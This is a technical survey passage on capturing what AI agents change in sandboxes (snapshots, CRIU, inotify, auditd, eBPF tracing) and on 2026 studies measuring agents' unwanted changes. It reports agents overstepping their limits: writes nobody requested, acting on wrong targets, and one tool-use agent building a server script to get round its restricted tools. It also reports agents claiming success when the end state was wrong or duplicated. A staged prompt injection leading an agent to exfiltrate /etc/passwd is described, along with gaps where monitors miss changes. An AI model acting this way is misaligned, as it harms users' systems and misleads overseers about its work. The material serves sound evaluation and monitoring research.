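An Amazon virtual machine took 353 seconds even with no modified data, which is too slow for saving after every turn. Podman used CRIU to save processes but took more than ten times as long as CRIU alone to save and restore 2 GB of memory. Much of Podman's time was therefore spent in the container software around CRIU.

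*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives preliminary results from later tests of Checkpoint-lite. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds, regardless of their size. Saving 1 GB of memory and file state took 1.46 seconds, while Podman with CRIU took 8.84 seconds. These times cover only the save, so they can't be compared directly with the table.

DAPLab also tested whether better snapshots help agents on Terminal-Bench. Twenty independent attempts per task solved less than 30% of the tasks in over two hours. An agent that searched from intermediate states saved by Waypoint solved as many in under ten minutes and eventually solved more. The same search did about as well as the independent attempts with Docker, and worse with Podman and CRIU.

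DAPLab blames the poor Podman result on slow saves and the loss of the terminal session. An interactive shell is attached to a terminal device, and saving only the shell process doesn't guarantee that the session will work after a restore. Waypoint saves the shell and its terminal session together. An evaluator may therefore need to check exported variables, the current directory and background jobs separately, even if CRIU has saved every process.

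DAPLab developed Waypoint and reports no repeated runs of this comparison. Graviet and Shah's agents, by contrast, did better from a fresh start than from saved states, so good snapshots don't guarantee better results.

### Incremental and occasional saves

Planarian, like Crab, makes its saves while the agent waits for the model, and its process saves are incremental. Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call and measured the effect on total task time:

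| Tasks | Planarian | Full snapshot with Podman |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% longer | 20% longer |
| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | Less than 3% longer | 59% longer |

With 8 GB of data, Planarian's second snapshot was 74 times faster than Podman's for memory and 231 times faster for files. After a restore, CRIU would normally have to save all the memory again, and part of Planarian's design avoids this. An evaluator who records a run without rolling it back doesn't have this problem and can use CRIU's ordinary incremental saves.

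Another way to reduce overhead is to save at fewer points and rebuild the states in between. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) does this to train agents that operate desktop and web applications. The system stores what each tool call changed on disk and keeps complete states in memory for only some of the calls. To rebuild any other state, it starts from the nearest earlier complete state and repeats the calls between the two.

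Its copies of a sandbox also share unchanged memory. A desktop sandbox and 16 copies of it used 10.0 GB, compared with 17.8 GB when CRIU made the copies. Each extra copy still needed about 0.5 GB, largely because some data, such as the display's image buffers, couldn't be shared.

An evaluator could take a snapshot every tenth turn and replay the turns in between when a diff shows something odd. But Huang and colleagues point out that replayed commands can have different results because of timing, background activity or replies from other computers. A replay can suggest which turn caused a change, but a snapshot taken at the time is better evidence.

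Database branches are less suited to saving every turn. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on tasks that create many branches, and none completed the benchmark. In a search with 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches. Doltgres completed 17% in two hours, because reads slowed as branches accumulated. One branch per run is a much lighter load, so these results don't rule out using branches for a single comparison.

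### An estimate for 500 runs

Consider a study with 500 runs of 100 turns each, or 50,000 turns. The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- A file snapshot takes 0.02 seconds, close to the slowest of Wu and colleagues' ZFS results.
- A full save takes one second, the top of the usual range for Crab's process saves, and writes 200 MB of memory. Wu and colleagues cite about 185 MB as typical for an agent program before it runs any large tools.
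- The selective policy follows the Claude Code figures. In every 100 turns it makes eight full saves and five file snapshots, and it spends 0.06 seconds per turn checking for changes.
- Each turn that changes files adds 1 MB of file data. This figure is a guess.
- Sandboxes don't compete for the disk.

The second and third policies also need a full save at the start of each run.

| Policy | Full saves | File-only snapshots | Total time | Storage |
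|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full save at the start and end | 1,000 | 0 | 17 minutes | 0.2 TB |
| Full save after every turn | 50,500 | 0 | 14 hours | 10 TB |
| Save only what changed | 4,500 | 2,500 | 2.1 hours | 0.9 TB |

If every turn lasted 3.34 seconds, the median in Wu and colleagues' recordings, the 500 runs would take about 46 hours of sandbox time. Fourteen hours of saves would add 30% if none overlapped with the model's replies, and far less if most did. Saving could add much more time on a crowded server. With the 3.78-fold slowdown that Claude Code had with 96 sandboxes, the runs would take about 175 hours of sandbox time.

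Process memory accounts for almost all of the storage. With 1 GB per save instead of 200 MB, the second policy would need about 50 TB. With incremental saves and the original 200 MB per full save, it would need about 1.3 TB if 12.2% of memory changed each turn, as in DeltaBox's tests.

For many studies, a combination would be better than any of the three. An evaluator could make a full save at the start and end of each run and take a file snapshot after every turn in between. This would take about 33 minutes in total and need only about 0.2 TB. The evaluator would know which turn changed each file, and could also list processes and open ports after each turn to see when programs started and stopped.

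### The cost of the diff

These estimates cover saving the state. Finding out what changed takes additional time, which the developers of these systems mostly haven't measured. Wu and colleagues timed ZFS snapshots but not `zfs diff`, and Dong and colleagues timed the switch to a new layer but not listing the old layer's contents. The closest measurement is for Crab's check, which works out the net change in 31 to 72 milliseconds but only has to establish whether anything changed.

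The time to take a snapshot and the time to compute a diff can grow in different ways. In BranchFS, the copy-on-write file system by Wang and Zheng, creating a branch takes the same time however much data there is, but merging it back takes longer the more the agent has changed. A diff that reads only the changed data should also take longer the more the agent has changed.

A diff that reads everything can take far longer than the snapshot. If hashing a sandbox takes 40 seconds, hashing at the start and end of 500 runs would take about 11 hours. Hashing at the start and after every turn would take about 560 hours if each run has 100 turns. If a list of hashes for 100,000 files takes up 15 MB, the lists would total 15 GB in the first case and about 760 GB in the second.

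Copy-on-write systems such as ZFS, Btrfs and DeltaBox avoid most of this work because they already record where new data is. The evaluator may still have to read the changed files to remove false entries and produce line diffs.

The evaluator can also take all the snapshots during the run and compute most of the diffs later, if at all. The evaluator first compares the start and end of each run. If a file disappeared during a 100-turn run, the evaluator can check whether it exists in the snapshot from turn 50, then turn 25 or 75, and so on. Seven checks are enough to find the turn when it disappeared, provided that it never came back. To find files that the agent created and later deleted, the evaluator still has to compare every pair of neighbouring snapshots.

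## Changes that snapshots miss

A diff misses changes reversed before the next snapshot and changes outside the capture scope. It also misses actions that change nothing in the sandbox, such as copying out a password, and effects that occur only after the last snapshot. An event trace, which logs operations as they happen, can record some of these, but traces also have gaps.

### Short-lived changes

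A short-lived change can be harmful, unlike the temporary file in the shop example (action 5). An agent might make a private file readable by every user while a script runs and then restore the permissions. Both snapshots would show the original permissions, even though any program on the machine could have read the file in between.

Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its consequences. Suppose the agent mistakenly sets the teapot's price to 2 dollars and corrects it a minute later. The diff of `products` shows only the correct price. If a customer bought a teapot during that minute, the diff of the orders table contains a sale at 2 dollars, but neither diff shows that the agent had set that price.

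### Changes on other computers

The test payment (action 6) exists only on the payment company's server. Guo and colleagues compared four systems that save sandboxes (Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox and DeltaBox), and none covers data held by outside services.

An evaluator can often widen the capture scope by listing the service's records before and after the run. Comparing the two lists of payments by ID would show the test payment. If other people use the same account, their payments will appear too. Guo and colleagues assume for their own snapshots that nobody else can alter the data the agent uses. Using a separate test account for each run makes that assumption true for the shop.

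Messages are harder to capture. If the agent emails a supplier, the sender's account may keep a copy that the evaluator can list. But the evaluator can't examine the supplier's mailbox or find out what the supplier did after reading the message. A log of outgoing requests, from a trace or a proxy like Planarian's, may be the best available record.

Local data outside the scope, such as a mounted volume, is a smaller problem because the evaluator can usually add it to the snapshots.

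### Reading and copying

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. It read `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, and sent it to another server. A file diff would show the results of the build but not the leak.

Zheng and colleagues' tracing tool, AgentSight, recorded the whole sequence, from the web page visit to the transfer. It merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model reviewed these and identified a likely attack. This was a single staged case, so it doesn't show how often such a review would succeed.

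File systems store the time of each file's last access, but this is poor evidence of whether an agent read the file. By default, Linux updates the time only if the file has changed since the last read or the stored time is more than a day old. It also doesn't show which program read the file, and an evaluator who hashes every file may update it too.

### Delayed effects

An agent might schedule a job that deletes old orders at midnight. If the evaluator takes the last snapshot at 5 p.m., the file diff contains the new line in the schedule, but all the orders are still in the database. The evaluator can find out what the job does by running it in a copy of the sandbox without network access.

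Some delayed actions are harder to spot. Suppose that the agent types this into an interactive shell:

```
(sleep 3600; python3 cleanup.py) &
```

An agent can tell a running shell to wait an hour and then run `cleanup.py`. During that hour, a process list shows the shell and `sleep 3600`, but the instruction to run `cleanup.py` exists only in the shell's memory.

Programs still running can also write files after the last snapshot. The shop's development server might collect log entries in memory and save them every few minutes. Stopping the container before the last snapshot may make the server write them immediately, but then the diff also includes any other changes that programs make as they shut down.

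A program that the agent never started may later act on the agent's files. In a test in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script created a file, and a separate monitoring program on the same computer read it tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. A snapshot taken when the agent finished would include the file but would not show what the monitoring program did with it.

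### File watchers: inotify and fanotify

Linux has two interfaces that notify a program when files change. The older one, inotify, reports when a program opens, reads, modifies, creates, deletes or renames a file in a watched directory. Inotify doesn't report which process or user was responsible, according to the Linux manual's *inotify(7)*.

An inotify watch on a directory doesn't cover its subdirectories, so the watching program has to add a watch for each new one. By then, the new subdirectory may already contain files. This is likely when pip installs a package, because it creates directories and fills them immediately. In wingolog's *correct or inotify* (2018), a programmer who spent a day trying to monitor a whole directory tree describes this problem and concludes that inotify can't support a correct monitor for one.

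The newer interface, fanotify, avoids the problem because it can watch an entire file system. It also gives the ID of the process that caused each event, but a short-lived process may exit before the watching program can look up its name.

Neither interface reports changes that another computer makes to a shared network drive. Both also miss changes made through memory mapping, in which a program attaches a file to its memory and edits the file by writing to that memory. The Linux manual's *fanotify(7)* lists both limits.

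Both interfaces put events in a queue. If the watching program reads them too slowly, the queue fills up and Linux discards further events. It adds an overflow marker, so the evaluator knows that events are missing but not which ones. Linux may also merge repeated events, so the number of events isn't a reliable count of writes.

### The Linux audit system

The audit system logs system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. An evaluator writes rules specifying which calls to log, and each entry identifies the process and user. The log can cover network connections and new processes as well as files.

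When a Linux audit rule watches a file, the audit system checks what access a program requested when it opened the file, according to the manual page *auditctl(8)*. It doesn't log every read and write, because they would overwhelm the log. The log can therefore include files that a program opened for writing but never changed. It can also include files that a program edits through memory mapping, because the program has to open them first.

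A background program, auditd, saves the entries to disk. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing real-time systems, explains that the kernel's buffer can overflow if system calls generate entries faster than auditd saves them. The buffer holds 64 entries by default. When it's full, the kernel can make programs wait up to a minute before discarding an entry, so an overloaded audit system may slow the agent's programs instead of losing events.

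The command `auditctl -s` prints the number of lost entries. The evaluator can set this counter to zero with `auditctl --reset-lost` before a run and check it afterwards.

### strace and eBPF

`strace` logs a program's system calls and, with the `-f` option, those of any processes the program starts. It pauses the program at each call, which keeps it from falling behind and losing events but can make the program much slower. By default, it prints only the first 32 characters of any data a program writes, but the evaluator can raise this limit.

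`strace` follows only the processes it's attached to. If the agent asks a database server that is already running to delete a table, `strace` records the request but not the server's changes to its files.

Tools based on eBPF, the kernel feature that Crab uses, can log file operations, new processes and network connections across the whole machine. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), this can be much faster than `strace`'s method, because the computer doesn't have to keep switching between the kernel and a separate tracing program.

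AgentSight uses eBPF and logs only the agent's process and its descendants. It also attaches to common encryption libraries, where it can read messages to the model before they are encrypted and messages from the model after they are decrypted. It increased the running time of three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

Agent-Warden, the tool by Cui and colleagues, follows files as well as processes. When one of the agent's processes writes a file, Agent-Warden marks that file and then any process that reads it, which is how it connected the monitoring program to the agent. It slowed a test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. It can't follow changes made through memory mapping or io_uring, a Linux interface through which programs submit file operations in batches. The audit system has separate rules for io_uring.

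### Lost events under load

Traces can lose most of their events when a program works quickly. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested four tracing systems with a benchmark that imitates a mail server and a script that repeatedly starts a small program. They chose these two workloads because they knew in advance how many system calls each would make, so they could count the missing entries.

Two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, lost about 66% and 98% of file creations and deletions, respectively, on the mail benchmark at full speed. Sysdig, a widely used tool, recorded everything only after the researchers slowed the benchmarks about threefold. Auditd lost nothing, but it made the programs run five to eight times slower.

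These tests were harsh because the benchmarks made system calls continuously on a two-core computer and the tools logged every read and write. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, but compiling a program or installing packages can produce similar bursts of system calls. An evaluator can reduce the load by logging file openings, creations, deletions and renames but not reads and writes.

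ProvBPF uses eBPF and still loses events, so eBPF alone doesn't prevent losses. Sekar and colleagues built their tool, eAudit, on eBPF too, but with smaller log entries and better buffering. It lost no events under loads that made the best earlier systems lose over 90% of them, and its overhead on the original two benchmarks was 4.5%.

### Reducing a trace to net changes

Many of the operations in an event trace leave no lasting change. Suppose that the agent's editor saves `cart.py` by writing a new file and then renaming it, as many editors do. Together with the temporary file, a simplified trace might be:

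```
create  /tmp/trace.log
write   /tmp/trace.log
create  /app/cart.py.tmp
write   /app/cart.py.tmp
rename  /app/cart.py.tmp  /app/cart.py
delete  /tmp/trace.log
```

The six events produce only one net change, to `cart.py`, and no line records a write to a file of that name. A script can work out the net change by processing the events in order and keeping a table of existing files. It follows renames, drops files that the agent created and later deleted, and ignores failed operations. Agent-Warden logs an operation only after it succeeds, so its log has no failed operations to ignore.

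The script also needs the first snapshot, because the trace alone may not show whether `cart.py` existed before the run. It needs both versions of the file to check whether the contents changed.

The log's size is another reason to reduce it. A three-minute run of Sekar and colleagues' mail benchmark produced 9 GB with sysdig, 26 GB with auditd and 41 GB with CamFlow. But the evaluator should keep the original entries for creations and deletions, because the reduced version omits `/tmp/trace.log`, as a diff does.

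### When a trace and a snapshot disagree

If the trace contains a write but the diff shows no change, both may be correct, because the program may have reversed the change or written the same contents again. The trace is better evidence of what happened during the run, and the diff of the final state.

A diff that compares only file sizes and modification times, as `docker diff` does, may miss a real edit that the trace recorded. Hashing both versions of the file shows whether its contents changed.

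If the diff shows a change that isn't in the trace, the evaluator should trust the diff and look for the reason the trace missed it. The tracing tool may have lost events, or the change may have come through memory mapping or a process it wasn't following. The inotify manual likewise advises programs to check their records against the actual files and rebuild the records if they don't match.

The trace and the snapshots may also cover slightly different periods. If the trace ends with the deletion of a file that is still in the last snapshot, the deletion may have happened just after the snapshot. Comparing their times will show whether it did.

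### What each method records

This table assumes that file snapshots cover the whole sandbox and include hashes, and that the event trace loses no events. The trace logs file operations, new processes and network connections, but not the data that programs read or write. "Partly" means the record contains some sign of the change but not all of it.

| Change or effect | File snapshots | Process checkpoints | Database row diff | Event trace | Lists from the outside service |
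|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source files edited and deleted (action 1) | Seen | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed |
| Package upgraded (action 2) | Seen | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed |
| Server left running (action 3) | Missed | Seen | Missed | Seen | Missed |
| Rows changed and added (action 4) | Partly | Missed | Seen | Partly | Missed |
| Temporary file created and deleted (action 5) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed |
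| Test payment created (action 6) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Seen |
| Value changed in a program's memory | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Secret read and sent out | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed |
| Scheduled job that hasn't run | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed |
| File written after the last snapshot | Missed | Partly | Missed | Partly | Missed |

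The trace gives the temporary file's name and the times it was created and deleted, but not its text. `strace` could have recorded the text if the evaluator had raised its limit on printed data. The trace shows a connection to the payment company for the test payment, but not what the agent requested. The trace records a file written after the last snapshot only if tracing is still running when the file is written.

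### Testing an instrument

The most direct test is to make known changes and count how many the instrument records. For example, this command creates and deletes 1,000 files:

```
for i in $(seq 1000); do echo $i > /tmp/p$i; rm /tmp/p$i; done
```

If a test creates and then deletes 1,000 files between two snapshots, a complete trace contains 1,000 creations and 1,000 deletions, while a diff of the snapshots contains none of the files. The evaluator should repeat the test while the sandbox compiles a large program, because a trace that is complete on an idle machine may lose events on a busy one.

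The planted changes should include at least one of each kind in the table, and the evaluator should report the results for each kind separately. If 95 of 100 planted changes are file edits and the other five are database changes, an instrument that catches every file edit but misses every database change still scores 95%.

Cui and colleagues ran their test workload 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two computers. They checked the results by hand, and all 120 runs produced the expected record. For any one combination of version and computer, 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. All the runs used the same sequence of operations, so they don't show how Agent-Warden would handle a different one.

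A run with no agent shows what the instrument records when no agent has changed anything. The evaluator starts the sandbox and the harness, waits as long as a normal run would take, and compares the snapshots. Some entries will come from the system's own activity, but others may come from the instrument. For instance, a file watcher that saves its log in a watched directory will keep recording its own writes.

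Recording changes can also affect the agent's results. Guo and colleagues tested an agent on video games and suspected that taking snapshots might change the games' timing, so they added a version that took snapshots but didn't let the agent return to them. This version scored higher than the one without snapshots. An evaluator can check for such effects by running some tasks with recording turned off.

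The evaluator should let unfinished work end before taking the last snapshot. Planarian waits for running commands and requests to finish before each snapshot. This doesn't give background programs time to finish, so the evaluator can stop the agent, take one file snapshot immediately and another ten minutes later, and compare the two to see what changed during the wait. No practical wait will cover a job that runs once a week, so the evaluator should also list all scheduled jobs.

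Tracing tools also need time to finish recording. Sekar and colleagues stopped their benchmarks at random moments and found that CamFlow, sysdig and auditd still had an average of 52,000 to 435,000 entries in memory, depending on the tool and the benchmark. An evaluator who deletes the sandbox or stops the tracing tool as soon as the agent finishes could lose the record of the agent's last actions.

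## What studies of agents have found with these records

In 2026, four groups of researchers measured what agents changed beyond their instructions and found unwanted changes in 0% to 68% of runs. The groups used different instruments and tasks and counted different things as unwanted, and each of these choices affects the figures.

### Vague instructions in software operations

Ji and colleagues built UnderspecBench to test what coding agents do when an instruction leaves out something important. It has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Every task comes with 32 versions of the instruction, while the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same. The versions combine:

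- four levels of clarity about the intended action;
- four levels of precision about the target, from its full name to phrases such as "the old one";
- two levels of possible damage, from a contained system to a shared production system.

Each run took place in a container with restricted network access, and the agent didn't have to ask for confirmation. Git, make and ordinary file commands were real, while larger tools such as kubectl, which manages servers, were simulated. After the run, a program combined a before-and-after diff of the files with the command logs and the simulated services' records. A run counted as crossing a boundary if the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required.

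| Agent and model | Did only the correct action | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, among runs where the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

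The paper's abstract gives the share of runs in which agents crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, but these figures exclude runs in which the agent did nothing. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Excluding inactive runs makes the most difference for DeepSeek-v4, which crossed a boundary in far more runs than the other models, mainly because it acted in 83% of its runs. When it acted, it crossed a boundary no more often than most of the others.

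The kind of missing information made a large difference. These figures combine all five set-ups and cover only runs where the agent acted:

| What the instruction left unclear | Wrong target, clearest to vaguest | Did too much, clearest to vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| The intended action | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |

When the target was vague, agents usually picked a plausible candidate instead of asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of all its runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Agents did too much about as often on shared production systems (54.3% of runs) as on contained ones (54.9%).

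How often agents did too much also varied with the type of system, from 14% of runs on issue-tracking tasks to 60% on deployment and traffic and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. The 77% figure is rough, because the paper lists seven tasks in that category but its limitations section mentions only three.

A simulated service records only the effects its developers programmed, so the study couldn't detect the unexpected chains of failures that can occur in a real cluster. Each task also has only one correct action, so a sensible alternative may count as a crossed boundary.

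### Unrequested writes in business software

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of giving agents access to business software. A terminal agent sent requests from a command line, a tool-use agent chose from a fixed set of tools, and a web agent used a browser. The 729 tasks covered ServiceNow (support requests), GitLab (code hosting) and ERPNext (accounts and stock). Each kind of agent ran with four models.

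The study's main aim was to compare success and cost. Its validators checked only that the requested state existed at the end, so an agent that also changed something else still passed. To find out how much the validators missed, Bechard and colleagues went through the logs of 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs and examined every request that could change data.

| What the audit looked for | Terminal agent | Tool-use agent |
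|---|---|---|
| A write on a task that asked only for information | 9 of 465 (1.9%) | 2 of 466 (0.4%) |
| A duplicate on a task that asked for one new record | 2 of 200 (1%) | None |

One of the two duplicates had passed the original check. The agent had created two problem records instead of one, but the validator checked only whether a matching record existed.

The counts are of runs, not tasks. The 200 runs, for example, come from four models each attempting 50 tasks. In one GitLab task, the agent only had to read the access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token. That task may account for three of the terminal agent's nine cases. With numbers this small, the difference between nine and two could also be due to chance.

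The audit also covered only some of the errors an agent can make. It checked for unrequested writes only on tasks that asked just for information, because any write there is clearly unrequested. It checked for duplicates only on ServiceNow tasks that asked for a new record. Roughly three-quarters of the tasks received neither check. If an agent updated an invoice as requested and also changed the customer's address, the audit would not have counted the address change.

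A log of requests also doesn't show what the server did with them. The terminal agent sent an average of 3.30 write requests per task, compared with 1.23 for the tool-use agent, but the software refused 31% of the terminal agent's attempts and 2% of the tool-use agent's. A count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the terminal agent changed. A count can also understate changes, because one accepted request can set off automatic changes that never appear in the agent's log.

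On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agent got around its limited tools by creating a server script that could run any code the agent's login allowed. The count of two unrequested writes leaves out at least ten of these tasks. Either those tasks called for more than information, or the audit didn't treat the scripts as unrequested. The appendix doesn't explain which.

Bechard and colleagues couldn't audit the web agent at all, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as a click that opens a menu. Comparing the server's database before and after each run would have let them audit all three kinds of agent.

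### Twenty attempts at the same task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 customer-service and office-support tasks in ThinkingBox, a sandbox with simulated business records. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes the records through tools. A program then compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the correct end state, which the researchers prepared in advance, rather than with the starting database. If the hashes differ, the run fails and the program lists the wrong values, missing records and extra records. Grading on 30 of the tasks also covers the agent's final message.

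Each model attempted every task 20 times from the same starting database:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (48%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 147 (29%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 31 (6%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. A study with one run per task would have missed this difference. The diff from a single run can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent usually does. Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, whose wording differs between attempts.

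Li and colleagues then analysed 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. Extra changes appeared in 34,575 of the failed runs, or 43% of failures and 28% of all runs. Wrong values appeared in 78% of failures, and 25% had something missing. These categories overlap, and an extra change doesn't always mean that the agent tried to do too much. For example, if it opens a support ticket for the wrong customer, the correct ticket is missing and the wrong one is extra.

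Most failed runs looked successful. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes data and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, its last tool call also returned no error. In one run, a customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent granted her a third extension that year, although the records showed that her type of account allowed only two. Every tool call that changed data worked, and only comparing the end state with the correct one revealed the mistake.

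ThinkingBox compares only the final state of the simulated business records. For 477 of the tasks, an agent could make the right changes, tell the customer something false and still pass. Li and colleagues left out tasks with several acceptable outcomes, so their results provide little evidence about the kind of vague request that caused the most trouble in UnderspecBench.

### Old desktop programs

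Many older programs have no interface for other software, so an agent has to read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) tested agents working this way on 28 Windows tasks, including adding a patient to a dental practice's records and setting up a payroll. Each run started in a fresh virtual machine. The researchers recorded the relevant state before and after each run, using file lists, hashes, open windows and, for some tasks, database rows.

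They sorted the runs by whether the agent reported success and whether the final state was acceptable. These are the numbers of tasks when experts had written the instructions:

| Model | Reported success, acceptable state | Did not finish, acceptable state | Reported success, unacceptable state | Did not finish, unacceptable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
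| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 left no unacceptable state, but it finished only one task. A rate of unwanted changes is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much work the agent completed.

Across the six models, agents reported success in 97 runs, and 19 of those (20%) had an unacceptable result. The paper doesn't report in how many of the 19 the agent reached its goal but also made an unwanted change. Unacceptable results also include mistakes in the requested work and wrong answers to questions. In one run, the agent added the patient as asked but saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

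Reintjes and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that a model had written after watching a recording of an expert. Claude Opus 4.6's acceptable successes fell from 22 to 14, and Sonnet, Haiku and Kimi also had fewer. But five of the six models had as many unacceptable results as before, and Gemini's fell from two to none. The poorer instructions mostly made agents give up or run out of time without doing damage. Each task was run only once, so small differences are unreliable. Three unacceptable results in 28 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 28%.

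The scope of the records also varied by task. Only four tasks, all in the dental program, used a comparison of database rows as the main check. When the agent had to register a patient in Open Clinic, another medical program, the main check was the record number it returned. That number could be correct even if the agent had also registered a second patient by mistake. Reintjes and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the state they monitored.

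### Why the rates differ

The studies would classify the same action differently. Suppose an agent in the shop sets the teapot's price correctly and then creates a discount code that nobody asked for. UnderspecBench's rule would count this as crossing a boundary. The business-software validators would pass the run, and the later audit wouldn't count it, because the task had asked for a change. ThinkingBox would fail the run and list an extra record. LegacyWorld would classify the run as a reported success with an unacceptable state if the researchers were monitoring the table of discount codes.

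*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used the SABench benchmark to test 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The benchmark's checker compares every successful write in the log of tool calls with a list of permitted writes, so it catches unpermitted writes even if the agent later reverses them. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one write that wasn't permitted.

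| What varies | Share of SABench runs with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|
| Model | 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| Task | 8.4% for clear requests, 38.8% for ambiguous ones |
| Counting rule | 15.2% for any write, 7.6% for writes visible to outsiders |

The rate varies more than fourfold between models and between types of task, and the counting rule can halve it. One of the paper's main findings is that 12.8% of the runs that met their goal contained an unauthorised write. That figure drops to 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, where the agent is supposed to ask a question before doing anything, but the checker treats the goal as met whatever the agent does.

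In UnderspecBench, too, the task mattered more than the agent. Making the target vague raised the rate of wrong targets from about 10% to 75%. The five agent set-ups differed by only 12 percentage points in how often they crossed a boundary when they acted.

Still, agents do seem to differ in ways that carry over from one instrument to another. Four models appear in both LegacyWorld and SABench:

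| Model | Unacceptable state in LegacyWorld | Unauthorised write in SABench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 12.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 of 28 (36%) | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate and Kimi K2.5 the highest in both LegacyWorld and SABench. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 completed almost nothing in LegacyWorld but met the goal in 88% of SABench runs.

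How often agents create duplicates also depends on their working conditions. The business-software audit found duplicates in only 2 of 200 runs. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents after faults that could leave them unsure whether a write had gone through, and three recent models produced duplicates in 20% to 26% of the affected runs. In another of the paper's experiments, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

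In the same paper, checking the current state still left duplicates in 18% to 19% of the affected runs, because the check couldn't detect requests that were still on their way. The rate fell to 12% when the check included those requests. An evaluator who takes the last snapshot too early can miss a change for the same reason.

The effect of capture scope is harder to estimate because none of these studies gives rates for the same runs under both a narrow and a wide scope. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between, for example, the business-software audit and ThinkingBox comes from what each instrument recorded. A group that saved complete snapshots could measure the effect without rerunning the agents, by counting changes in the source files alone, then in all files, and then in the files and the database together.

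### Why an average would mislead

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning because it would combine deleted branches, extra database rows, attempts to replace a token and mistyped insurance numbers. Some rates are shares of all runs, while others leave out runs in which the agent did nothing or include only tasks that asked for information.

The results also depend on how many difficult tasks the researchers chose to include. A quarter of UnderspecBench's instructions use the vaguest description of the target. If only a tenth had used it, the agents would probably have crossed fewer boundaries, even if they had responded to each kind of instruction in the same way. Similarly, the researchers planted the damage in 10 of YoloFS's 11 tasks, so that count doesn't show how often ordinary commands do harm.

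Weighting each study by its number of runs wouldn't help, because ThinkingBox's 121,680 runs would far outweigh LegacyWorld's 336, even though the ThinkingBox runs repeat the same 507 tasks. Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems.

### What to disclose about a capture

Readers can interpret a rate of unwanted changes only if they know how the researchers recorded and counted them. A paper should give at least the following:

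- The capture scope, including every directory, database, service and type of process, and anything the researchers left out or ignored. If it varies by task, the paper should list it for each one.
- The times of the snapshots, including whether the first came after the set-up, how long the researchers waited before the last, and whether they paused running programs.
- The method of comparison, such as hashes or modification times for files, and whether the record covers net changes, logged operations or only requests.
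- The rule for calling a change unwanted, and whether it includes mistakes in the requested work.
- The number of runs and of separate tasks, with results for all runs, for runs in which the agent acted and for runs that reached the goal.
- The results of tests with planted changes and of runs without an agent.

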